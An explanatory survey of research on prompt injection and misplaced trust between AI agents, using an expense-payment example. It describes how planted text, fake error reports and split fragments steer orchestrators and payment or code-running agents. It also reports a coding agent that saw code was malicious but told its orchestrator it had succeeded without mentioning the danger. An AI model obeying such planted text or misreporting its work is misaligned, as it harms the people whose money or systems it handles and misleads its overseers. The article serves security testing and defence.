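# Prompt injection and misplaced trust between AI agents: what adversarial testing has shown

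## What prompt injection between agents is and how it is tested

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. It does the most damage in agents, language models that pursue a task over several steps and can act through tools such as email, a database or a payment system. Developers now connect agents into multi-agent systems, where one agent's output becomes another's input. Inter-agent injection is prompt injection that reaches an agent through a message from another agent.

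Suppose an employee files an expense claim with a $40 taxi receipt and a short form. A reader agent opens both and writes a summary. An orchestrator, the agent that divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, uses the summary to decide what happens to the claim. A payment agent, the only one of the three that can move company money, pays it. The finance department set up these agents with one standing instruction, to pay claims that meet the company's rules.

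Suppose the form also contains a line, meant for software rather than accountants, with a statement that a manager has approved the claim and an instruction to pay it. No manager has seen the claim. Whether the $40 is paid depends on three agents and the ordinary code around them.

### One channel for instructions and data

A language model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), including both the finance department's instruction and the employee's form. Developers mark the parts with role labels such as "user" or "tool output", and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. A model should use text from a tool as information and never follow it as an instruction. But the model has to learn this rule in training, because its architecture doesn't enforce it.

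Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older problem in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before any outside text goes in. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this solution does not carry over because natural language has no grammar like SQL's that lets a parser tell code from data. For example, an honest expense form may ask for payment by Friday. That sentence is data for the reader agent and also a request the company wants to honour, so a filter that removed anything phrased as an instruction would remove much of the form.

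Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role labels affect models' internal activations. They wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained simple classifiers on the activations, so that the classifiers could learn only what the label contributed. When they then tested text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label, the classifiers still assigned it a 79% to 88% probability of being user text in three of the models. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In a related experiment, removing the injected text's imitation of a trusted role while keeping its content reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. This suggests that style helps cause the attack's success and isn't merely correlated with it.

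Researchers disagree about how far training can fix this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says labels and warnings are useful but don't create a hard security boundary, and it lists better separation inside the model as an open research direction. *Adaptive Evaluation* concludes that the separation has to come from outside the model. That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the failure of current models does not prove that every future model must fail. This disagreement makes little practical difference to a finance department installing a payment agent this year.

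### Direct, indirect, and from a peer agent

In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. For example, a clerk with access to the expense system might try to persuade it to ignore its rules. This attacker is at least someone the finance department knows.

An indirect injection arrives in a document, web page or tool result, as the line on the expense form did. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe this attack in full. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. The paper showed that once an application retrieves outside text, someone with no access to the application can plant instructions in text it is likely to retrieve, making the user the victim. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications built with GPT-4.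 They also described a model in one application writing an injection into memory that other applications share.

When the text arrives from a peer agent (another agent in the same system), the receiver has less information for judging it. Suppose the reader agent's summary reports that a manager approved the claim. The orchestrator receives this in the reader's words, not the employee's, so it loses the statement's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it.

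The orchestrator also has to act on such reports, or there would be no point in dividing the work. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the content agents produce from the status reports, error messages and progress updates that steer the system. An attacker who influences these reports and messages can change which agent acts next. The paper describes the sub-agents as laundering the attacker's request into trusted output. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes this as an implicit trust relationship, in which one agent accepts another's output as valid without checking it.

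### The confused deputy

Triedman and colleagues classify their attack as an instance of the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler open it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

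Hardy attributed the problem to the fact that the compiler "serves two masters". It held one authority from the user and another from the operators, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Nobody had broken in, and the code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it. When someone lacks an authority and gets a program that legitimately has it to use it for them, the program is a confused deputy.

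The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler. The finance department has authorized it to draw on the company account, but it acts on a request that began with an employee who has no such authority. Each delegation, from orchestrator to reader and from orchestrator to payment agent, crosses a trust boundary, which is a point where information or authority passes between parties that the system should not trust equally. The boundary between the employee and the reader agent is easy to see, but it is easy to miss the one between the orchestrator and the payment agent because the company owns both.

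Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the user's own output file, and the compiler would use that token to write the output, so it would not overwrite the billing file. In the expense system, the equivalent is an approval record that a manager creates in ordinary software for one claim and one sum.

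In December 2025 David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that models are "inherently confusable" deputies, so designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. He recommended safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do. He also passed on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under this rule, an agent that has read the employee's form could ask for payment, as the employee can, but could not approve it.

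### What the protocols carry

Two open standards now carry much of this traffic. One of them, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects an agent to tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) allows a server to offer documents, message templates and callable functions to a model. It calls for user consent before any tool runs, but states that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles and leaves consent screens and access controls to developers. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists stricter rules for handling credentials in the July revision. For example, a client must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server with another. These rules help establish who is connecting, but they do not separate instructions from data in what a tool returns.

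The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task, the messages about the task and the artifact the task produces. The calling agent cannot see the other agent's tools or plan. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an authorisation check on every request but lets each agent define its own rules. A signature on a card can prove that nobody altered the card, but Ghumare notes that the developer must still decide whether to delegate work to the organisation that holds the signing key.

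If the payment agent belonged to an outside payroll firm, A2A could carry the $40 task to it and the receipt back. The developers would still need to build a way to check whether a manager had approved the claim.

### Testing the system and not only the model

The simplest safety test gives a model a bad request and records whether it refuses. If the payment agent's model refused unauthorised payments in such a test, we would still learn little about the expense system, because the request that reaches the model there will look authorised.

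Runtime adversarial testing means attacking a running system, with its tools, memory and messages in place, to find where its guardrails fail. A guardrail is any measure meant to stop unwanted behaviour. Examples include refusals learned in training and permission gates, which are ordinary code outside the model that checks whether an action is authorised before it takes effect.

Triedman and colleagues make the clearest case for testing at this level. They attacked three open-source multi-agent frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. Earlier indirect injections almost never made these systems run malicious code, but attacks aimed at the coordination between agents, delivered through a web page, succeeded 45% to 64% of the time when averaged across models. In several runs, the system still executed harmful code after one of its agents had refused. The models date from early 2025 or before,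 so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more lasting finding is that a system can be vulnerable even when each of its agents resists injection.

Agents that keep memory between sessions create another gap in testing. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark that covers attacks building up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the omission is serious. If the reader agent stores a false note about an employee in March and relies on it in May, a test that resets the system after every claim will miss the attack.

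Such tests have three targets, and the expense system has all of them.

- **The limits of guardrails.** Does the payment agent keep to the spending limit when a request is unusual, or when the work reaches it in pieces?
- **Injection.** Does text on the form change what the reader agent does?
- **Trust between agents.** Does the payment agent accept the orchestrator's word that a manager approved, when it would demand proof from a stranger?

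One failure can involve all three, which is a reason to record every message and not just the final outcome.

### What a success rate measures

Most studies report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the tester's forbidden outcome occurs. Each study defines that outcome for itself. A tester of the expense system could count a success when the reader agent repeats the false approval, when the orchestrator requests payment (a requested action), or when the system carries out the payment (a committed action). The same set of trials could therefore produce three very different rates, each correct under its own definition.

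The number of tries matters just as much. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined tests of jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's refusals, but their arithmetic applies equally to agents. If an attack has probability *p* of working on one independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, the chance of at least one success is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that credited one method with a success if any of 392 responses worked, but counted only one response from the other. It reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues also took a set of harmful prompts without any jailbreak, sampled an old Llama 2 model 50 times on each, and got a success rate of 83%. A 1% chance per claim matters to a company that processes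 thousands of claims a year.

Then there is the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Write α for the true success rate, TPR for the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR for the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can make two equally unreliable systems appear to fail at different rates, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose both systems fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but with a different mix of false positives and false negatives. The reported failure rates can then be 60% and 46%. Agent tests can avoid some of this error because testers can check some outcomes directly, for example by looking at a bank ledger to see whether a payment happened, but it is harder to score whether the orchestrator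 "trusted" the reader agent.

A fixed attacker runs the same prepared attacks whatever the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows or learns the defence and changes the attack in response. Ye and colleagues cite earlier studies in which human testers and adaptive attacks approached 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on fixed benchmarks. They attribute this to models learning to recognise familiar attacks without learning to track where text came from. Part of the gap may also come from the arithmetic above, since an adaptive attacker usually gets many tries and a benchmark item often gets one. Either way, a low attack success rate on a fixed set mainly shows that the model resists the attacks in that set. Adaptive tests are limited too, because their results depend on the attacker's skill and budget.

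Testers should also measure how much useful work a defended system still does, because an expense system that never pays anyone has an attack success rate of zero. They should run honest claims through the same system and count how many it pays correctly, including honest claims that arrive in the same batch as a planted one. If a filter stopped every attack but also blocked a third of honest taxi receipts, a real finance department would probably drop it within a month, and staff would look for ways around it.

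### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that an attack is possible, or that a defence must fail under stated assumptions, but not how often either happens. Laboratory experiments are better for identifying causes, but they usually use small, artificial systems. If researchers change only the sender's label on a message, any consistent difference in the agent's response comes from the label. Automated attacks try far more variations than a person could. The weaknesses they find are real, but a better search might find others.

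In live trials, people spend days or weeks interacting with agents that have lasting memory and working tools. These trials reveal failures nobody thought to test for, but they are seldom controlled or large enough to estimate how often such failures occur. Incident reports prove that something went wrong in a deployed system, which no experiment can do. However, they don't include the number of failed attempts, and they exist only when somebody noticed the problem and chose to publish it.

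## How a planted instruction travels: models of the threat

In the expense system, the planted line has to get through three agents before any money moves. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to trace its path. "SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge, a kind of survey that tries to fit a field's results into one framework. This one draws on 197 works, of which 115 had passed peer review or collected at least ten citations. The other 82 were included mostly to show where the field is heading.

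Yang and colleagues treat an attack as a path that starts from the attacker's position, crosses one or more interfaces between parts of the system, and ends in a failure of the system as a whole.

### From the form to the bank account

An attacker can start from one of four positions. An outsider controls only content or services that the system reads. A user works through the normal interface. A member controls one or more of the agents. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router or the memory store.

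The interfaces where influence can cross are the admission of inputs and new agents, messages, stored state, delegated authority, group decisions such as votes, and the system's own monitoring. The failures fall into seven families, including spread beyond the point of entry, leaks between agents, corrupted group decisions, and misuse of authority passed along a chain of agents.

The main example in *SoK* is an attack in which outside content passes through honest agents to one with a privileged tool. The $40 claim takes the same route.

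1. **Admission.** The employee counts as an outsider here, because they control the form and nothing else. The system accepts the form because employees are supposed to file forms.
2. **Message.** The false approval reaches the orchestrator in the reader agent's summary.
3. **Stored state.** If the orchestrator saves the summary in the claim's record, any agent that opens the record later will find the approval there, with no sign that it came from the employee.
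4. **Delegated authority.** The orchestrator asks the payment agent to pay $40. It is entitled to make such requests, and the sum is within the limit. The payment agent pays.

A check at any one of these points could find nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare the last step with the first to see that no manager was involved. Yang and colleagues call this a transitive authorisation failure, in which an instruction or a grant of authority passes from agent to agent and has effects outside its original purpose or scope.

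### Whether the other agents matter

Any model that read the form and had access to the payment tool might have sent the $40, so the payment doesn't necessarily show that the agents trusted each other too much.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four roles that interaction can play. Three of them can be tested simply, by removing the relation between the agents, running the same attack and seeing whether the effect remains. Suppose the three-agent system pays the planted claim in 30 of 100 trials. The developers could then rebuild it as one agent that both reads forms and makes payments, and run the same attack again.

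- If the single agent also pays about 30 times, the effect is *inherited*. The system has an ordinary injection weakness that happens to sit inside a group of agents.
- If the single agent pays 5 times, the effect is *amplified*. The weakness was already there, and interaction made it worse.
- If the effect disappears altogether, *composition* created it.

Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) give an example of composition in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They put one fragment in a user's query and another in a compromised remote agent. Each looked benign alone, and the harmful behaviour appeared when the system's routing brought them together. Existing filters did not reliably stop the attack because neither fragment contained much to detect. Yang and colleagues credit this study with isolating the effect, because it tested the fragments separately as well as together.

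The fourth role is *structurally multi-agent*. The removal test doesn't apply to it, because one agent can't collude with itself or rig a vote. Removing the relation would also remove the thing under study, so the experimenter has to keep the group and vary the relation, for example by changing who can message whom. Limits on how many faulty voters a group can tolerate belong in this category.

The removal test does not isolate the effect of the relation between agents, because merging three agents into one also changes the instructions, the length of the input and the set of tools. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such design choices often change together, and that interaction sometimes makes a system safer. For studying trust in particular, keeping all three agents and changing only the sender's label is more informative, and experiments on peer trust do roughly this.

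### What 44 evaluations left out

Most studies make neither comparison. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main contribution was a security evaluation of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 studied effects that a single agent might also show, but only six compared the system with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack worked under their conditions, but not whether interaction made any difference. Thirty-six works, including some of those 21, studied effects with no meaningful single-agent version, and 12 of the 36 varied the relation they were studying.

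A paper can report a 60% attack success rate in a five-agent system without providing any evidence about trust between agents, because it may have measured only how easily one model follows injected text.

The reporting has other gaps. Only 18 of the 44 works gave an exact number of agents. Thirteen calculated an attack success rate of their own, but they counted different events, so their percentages can't be ranked against each other. Twenty examined full execution traces, but only one of those also recorded which events depended on which. Without that information, a trace may show that one agent received a false statement and another later made a payment, but not whether the statement caused the payment.

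Membership was fixed in 42 of the works, and the other two let some agents create new agents under a single administrator. This is a large gap, because protocols such as A2A exist partly to let agents from different organisations work together. The reviewers coded the works themselves, and another team might classify some differently, but many classifications would have to change before six out of 21 became a good result.

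### Five questions for a defence

Yang and colleagues compare defences by asking five things, which we can put as questions to anyone selling or building one:

1. Which attack path or failure is it supposed to stop?
2. How much of the execution can it see?
3. What can it change, and at what point?
4. Which agents, components and conditions must remain trustworthy for it to work?
5. If it fails, what can the operators still contain, revoke or repair?

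A filter that reads every message from the reader agent to the orchestrator, for example, targets injection through messages and can block a message before the orchestrator acts. Because it reads the summary but not the form, it works only if the summary preserves whatever was suspicious about the original text. It does not stop a false approval that reaches the payment agent through the claim's stored record, and it does not help with recovery.

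*AgentWorm* (2026) shows that a defence can block an attack's harmful command without stopping its spread. The study tested a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents. It counted a full success only when the attack persisted in an agent's configuration, ran its harmful command and spread to another agent. Restricting the commands that agents could run blocked the harmful command and so reduced the full success rate to zero. But the attack persisted and spread about as often as before, because agents changed their configuration files through a separate mechanism.

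A sandbox that discarded file changes at the end of each session broke the cycle. The experiment used only five trials per condition, but the result follows from the sandbox's design, since no file carrying the attack could last beyond the session. None of the 14 active deployments whose settings the researchers found on GitHub had turned the sandbox on. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but there is no obvious reason they would all be unusually careless.

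Containing an attack does not undo the damage already done. In the expense system, deleting the form would not remove the false approval from the claim's record, and revoking the payment agent's credentials would not bring back the $40. Yang and colleagues say recovery requires finding everything that descended from the attack, revoking inherited authority, repairing stored state and checking that the repair worked. They found that researchers evaluate recovery less directly than prevention or containment.

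### When spread dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives how fast operators have to clean up affected agents in a simplified population. The agents chatted in random pairs and kept recent images in memory. The researchers planted an image altered to make the model misbehave, and agents passed it on as they chatted. In a simulation with one million agents, nearly all were misbehaving within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computation, that run began with the image in 1,024 agents rather than one.

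In each round, half the agents ask questions and half answer. Only the agent asking can infect its partner. The model has two rates:

- The infection rate, β, is the chance that a carrier asking a question infects a clean partner.
- The recovery rate, γ, is the chance that a carrier stops carrying the image during a round. In the simulation this depended on memory size, because newer images eventually pushed the old one out.

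Let *c* be the share of agents that are carriers. A random pair has a *c*(1 − *c*) chance of matching a carrier who asks with a clean agent who answers. There is one pair for every two agents, so new infections add β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 to the share in each round, while recoveries subtract γ*c*. In a large population this gives

d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*.

When carriers are rare, 1 − *c* is close to 1, so the share of carriers can grow only if β/2 is greater than γ. **The spread dies out if β ≤ 2γ.** Otherwise the share settles at 1 − 2γ/β. The 2 comes from the pairing rule, under which a carrier asks questions, and so can infect others, in only half of its rounds on average.

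For example, let the infection rate β be 0.6 and the recovery rate γ be 0.1. Since β is more than 2γ, the infection survives and settles at 1 − 0.2/0.6, or two thirds of the agents. In a company with 300 agents, about 200 would be carriers at any time, even though each carrier has a 10% chance of recovering in every round. Doubling the recovery rate or halving the infection rate would bring this down to about 100.

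At a recovery rate of 0.3, the company reaches the threshold and the infection dies out slowly. Starting from 200 carriers, the equation gives about 10 after 100 rounds. At 0.4, fewer than one carrier remains after about 42 rounds. A defender should therefore aim for a recovery rate somewhat above the threshold.

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition, but they found that a smaller memory helped. In one setting, cutting the memory from ten images to two reduced the share of agents misbehaving in round 16 from 78% to 54%, though it still passed 90% a few rounds later.

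### Where real systems break the model

The formula is better for comparing defences than for forecasting an outbreak. Operators would have to measure both rates in their own system, and several of its assumptions rarely hold.

**Agents don't communicate at random.** Our payment agent receives messages only from the orchestrator. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated personal assistants whose only contact is through files their users exchange. In the larger simulations, an attack on assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna still reached 60% to 80% of them, through chains of up to eight hand-offs, so sparse contact doesn't guarantee safety. The main attack needed assistants to have access to an outside service, so strict limits on outgoing traffic would remove that mechanism.

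The infection rate varies. When the assistants in that study had to pass the attack on from memory alone, they summarised, paraphrased or dropped parts of it, and it weakened with every hand-off.

**One message can reach many agents.** *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of financial agents, uses the reproduction number, which is the expected number of new infections that one infected agent causes. If each message has a 5% chance of infecting its reader, an agent that writes to three others causes 0.15 new infections on average, and the attack dies out. On a forum where 40 other agents read every post, the same 5% chance gives two new infections, and the attack grows. The study calculates that a forum with more than ten agents would push the reproduction number above one, the threshold for growth, even for the most resistant model it considered. A company that switches to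 a much more resistant model could therefore end up no safer if it also gives its agents a common message board.

**Agents may be able to communicate through routes that nobody planned.** *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined public set-ups for testing agents, where each test is supposed to run separately. With the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents, two separate containers shared a network and could pass information to each other. Another tool, Harbor, gave each session its own network, and the direct connection failed. The probe used no models, so it shows that a route exists but not that agents would find it.

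**An infected agent may never recover on its own.** In *Agent Smith*, agents recover when new images push the infected one out of memory. A false note in lasting memory can stay until somebody deletes it, which puts the recovery rate γ close to zero. In the formula, if γ is zero, any infection rate above zero ends with every agent infected.

In *Agent Smith*, an attacker infects the first agent, but Wu and colleagues consider agents that misbehave without any attacker. They gave four model set-ups 20 scenarios. The models took the prohibited action 0% to 5% of the time on normal tasks, and 40% to 95% of the time when they resumed work in which the harmful plan was already under way. The rates for resumed work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone directly asked for the same harm. The researchers inserted the unsafe history as the agent's preceding state, which is probably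 more persuasive than a message from another agent, and they did not observe a chain of agents infecting each other. Still, a low failure rate on normal tasks is weak evidence that a bad plan won't spread once one agent has it.

### Promptware and where to interrupt it

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) look at the same problem from the attacker's side. They argue that prompt injection has grown into something closer to malware. They call it promptware, meaning input designed to carry out malicious activity through an application's model. They describe a kill chain, the security term for the series of stages in an intrusion, with seven stages.

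| Stage | What happens | Where a defender can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's input | Filter inputs; fix the plan before the agent reads outside text |
| Privilege escalation | The model drops a trained refusal or an operator's rule | Train the model to resist; require several agents to agree |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text gets the model to reveal what tools and data are within reach | Brodt and colleagues found no specific defence |
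| Persistence | The text survives into later sessions | Ask a person before saving to long-term memory; reset memory |
| Command and control | The compromised application keeps fetching new instructions | Prevent persistence; stop it fetching untrusted text |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, users or applications | Limit the tools available at each step; isolate sensitive data; detect text that copies itself |
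| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the data, payment or other result | Check each action against what the user authorised; run it in a sandbox |

Brodt and colleagues applied the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but seven of 12 did in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. The total is therefore 22, but the abstract gives it as at least 21 and the introduction as at least 15. No case went beyond five stages. The sample consists of prominent cases and mixes research demonstrations with real attacks, so it shows what has become possible, not how often such attacks happen.

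Blocking one stage of an attack doesn't always stop it, although the word "chain" can suggest otherwise. Brodt and colleagues say that attackers can skip or merge stages. Command and control does depend on persistence, so preventing persistence also prevents command and control. But the $40 claim needs only initial access, movement between agents and the final payment. It doesn't need a jailbreak, because paying claims is the payment agent's job, and it doesn't need to persist in memory. Refusal training and memory resets therefore wouldn't stop the payment, even if both worked perfectly.

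Brodt and colleagues advise designers to assume that initial access will happen and to limit what can follow. Yet the research they reviewed offers many defences against initial access and privilege escalation and only three against lateral movement, the stage at which the employee's words become the orchestrator's request. They also found that every defence offering strong prevention made the system noticeably less useful, which may help explain why developers keep adding input filters.

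## Experiments on whether agents trust other agents too much

A payment agent might refuse an employee who asks it to pay a claim without approval, yet pay when the orchestrator sends the same request. Researchers often describe this as agents trusting other agents too much. Their experiments can only record compliance, meaning that an agent does for one sender what it won't do for another. Trust is one possible explanation for the difference. Others are that the receiving agent has lost the information it needed to see a problem, or that the request looks like part of its job.

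### One request by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) contains the most direct comparison. The researchers built three small applications in which a model could run commands on a computer, and tried to get the model to install malware. In the first, the request came from the user. In the second, it was in a document that the agent retrieved while answering an ordinary question. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and then called a second agent, which had access to the terminal. An attack counted as successful if the malware ran and connected to the attacker's machine, so nobody had to judge the model's answer.

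The third version of the paper gives one yes-or-no result per route for each of 17 models. Seven models (41.2%) ran the malware when the instruction came from the user, nine (52.9%) when it came from the document, and 14 (82.4%) when it came from the peer agent. The researchers concluded that models apply much more lenient rules to other agents than to people.

The results for individual models give some support to the claim that models are more likely to run malware for a peer agent than for a user. Eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Opus, refused the user but ran the malware for a peer. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. If the route made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The evidence that a peer is riskier than a document is weaker. Seven models ran the malware only for the peer and two only with the document, and chance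 would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Both calculations treat the models as independent, which can overstate the evidence because several come from the same developer. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about whether Llama 3 8B ran the malware for the user.

A bigger problem is that the two tests differed in more than the sender. The system prompt in the peer test described calls from other agents to complete specific operations, while the one in the user test described requests from users. The second agent also received the request from the first agent instead of finding it in a document. The matched design therefore leaves at least three factors (who sent the request, how much of its history came with it, and how the system prompt described the receiving agent's job), although the researchers argue that it leaves mutual trust as "the sole relevant factor".

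### Why the later figures are higher

Later versions of the paper report much higher numbers.

| Route | Third version, 17 models | Later versions, 18 models |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | 7 (41.2%) | 17 (94.4%) |
| Retrieved document | 9 (52.9%) | 15 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | 14 (82.4%) | 18 (100%) |

One extra model can't explain this. The later tests combined different wordings of the request with different ways of packaging the command, so each model faced more attempts. When the attack came through a document, the most effective single combination worked on 14 of the 18 models (77.8%), while the headline figure is 15 of 18 (83.3%). That fits counting a model as vulnerable if any combination worked. When the attack came from a peer agent, a single combination compromised all 18 models, and the agents otherwise carried on with their normal task.

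Counting a model as vulnerable if it fails on any prompt makes a high total likely, because each extra prompt is another chance to fail. A model that fails on each prompt 20% of the time will usually pass a test with one prompt, but will usually fail at least once in a test with six independent prompts.

Counting the models that fail at least once shows how widespread a weakness is, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. But a model that fails once in 50 attempts adds as much to the count as one that fails every time, so a finance department can't use the count to estimate how many of 1,000 planted claims its payment agent would pay.

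The later version has a more alarming headline but makes a weaker case about trust between agents. The gap between the number of models compromised through the user and through a peer agent fell from seven to one. In the third version, the number rose steadily from user to document to peer, but in the later version the user's request compromised more models than the document did. When nearly every model fails on every route, a count of compromised models can no longer show that one route is worse, though the rate of compromise per attempt still could.

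### Hostile web pages in working systems

Triedman and colleagues tested whole systems instead of comparing senders. They gave AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT the harmless task of looking at a web page or file. The page or file contained text that resembled the error reports agents send each other and pointed to hostile code. The researchers altered the agent that runs code so that it left a marker instead of running the attack, and they counted the markers.

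With GPT-4o as the model, the attack reached that point in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on how the system coordinated its agents:

| System | How it chooses the next agent | Success with a web page | Success with a local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | An orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 97% |
| Crew AI | Its default orchestrator | 62% | 68% |
| AutoGen, Selector | An orchestrator without a ledger | 65% | 95% |
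| AutoGen, Round-Robin | A fixed order | 73% | 87% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | Its default set-up | 90% | 8% |

Each web figure comes from about 60 trials: two phrasings of the user's task and three styles of error report, with ten repetitions of each combination. These are rates per attempt, so they are more informative than a count of models. But they don't reliably rank the systems, because MetaGPT was the most vulnerable to the web page and by far the least vulnerable to the local file. Some of the paper's averages across models also don't match its detailed figures. For the round-robin system, the four models' rates average 76.5%, but the paper reports 58%.

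When users directly asked these systems to run malicious code, the ones using GPT-4o never did, and they refused outright in 72% of cases. The model's own refusals gave little indication of how the system would behave.

Triedman and colleagues explain the result as a confused deputy problem. The agent that reads the page passes on the page's false error as a report about the task, and the orchestrator, which is allowed to have code run, then tries to fix the error. In the round-robin system, no orchestrator picks the next agent, but the agents still read and act on each other's reports.

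In the logs of several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the code was malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then told the orchestrator that it had succeeded, without mentioning the danger. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code. I think this was more a failure of reporting than of trust, because the orchestrator might have stopped if it had received the warning.

The success rate also depended on which model filled which role. On Crew AI, the web attack succeeded 62% of the time when GPT-4o filled every role and 43% when the smaller GPT-4o mini did. The rate was 30% when GPT-4o orchestrated GPT-4o mini agents and 17% when GPT-4o mini orchestrated GPT-4o agents. The mixed-team rates would be hard to predict from tests of either model alone. They come from one framework, so they are a poor basis for recommending mixed teams.

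The experiments do not show how much the relation between agents contributed to the results, because the researchers varied the attack but never removed that relation. To measure its contribution, they would have needed to test a single agent with the same tools on the same page.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration that an attack could copy itself from agent to agent through ordinary text, without the altered images used in *Agent Smith*. According to Triedman and colleagues, systems using GPT-4o took harmful actions, such as leaking data, more than 80% of the time. The work shows that agents will pass on a bad instruction. They might do so because they defer to each other or because each one is separately vulnerable to the same text.

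### Trust as a setting in the prompt

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to vary trust directly. They paired a custodian agent, which held sensitive information, with a seeker agent that asked for help with a task. They set the custodian's trust in the seeker to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded what the custodian disclosed. The experiment covered 19 scenarios set in companies, deep-sea archaeology and a Mars colony, and produced 1,488 conversations.

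The standard for disclosure was the minimum necessary information, the least that the seeker needs for its task. A project manager who is preparing a budget needs the team's total pay, for example, and doesn't need anyone's name, salary or home address. The over-exposure rate is the share of conversations in which the custodian's output goes beyond this minimum. For a scenario *S* and trust level τ,

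OER(*S*, τ) = conversations with excess disclosure / all conversations.

The rate does not measure how much the custodian disclosed, so one unnecessary job title and a full payroll file each count as one over-exposure. Xu and colleagues also used a strict version in which no sensitive information is permitted and any sensitive disclosure counts. They describe the result as a conservative upper bound.

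| Model and framework | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, AgentScope | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek, AgentScope | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen, AgentScope | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B, AgentScope | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, LangGraph | 26% | 46% | 47% |
| DeepSeek, AutoGen | 38% | 55% | 56% |

Over-exposure rose with trust in every row. The increase from the lowest trust setting to the highest ranged from 18 percentage points for DeepSeek in AutoGen to 66 for Llama 3 8B. The framework also had a large effect. When trust was low, DeepSeek disclosed too much three times as often in AutoGen as in AgentScope. Results for individual scenarios were less regular, and over-exposure fell as trust rose in some AutoGen scenarios. Some irregularity is expected, since there were only about four conversations for each combination of scenario, trust level and system.

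To summarise how much trust matters, Xu and colleagues calculate authorisation drift, the variance of the over-exposure rate across trust levels. With equal weights this is

AD = average of (OER at each level − mean OER)².

GPT in AgentScope has a mean rate of 0.267 and a drift of 0.024. The paper ranks LangGraph as the framework most sensitive to trust, with a drift of 0.0296. But the three LangGraph rates in the paper give a drift of about 0.009, which would put it well below AgentScope's 0.027. This discrepancy affects the ranking of frameworks but not the general increase with trust.

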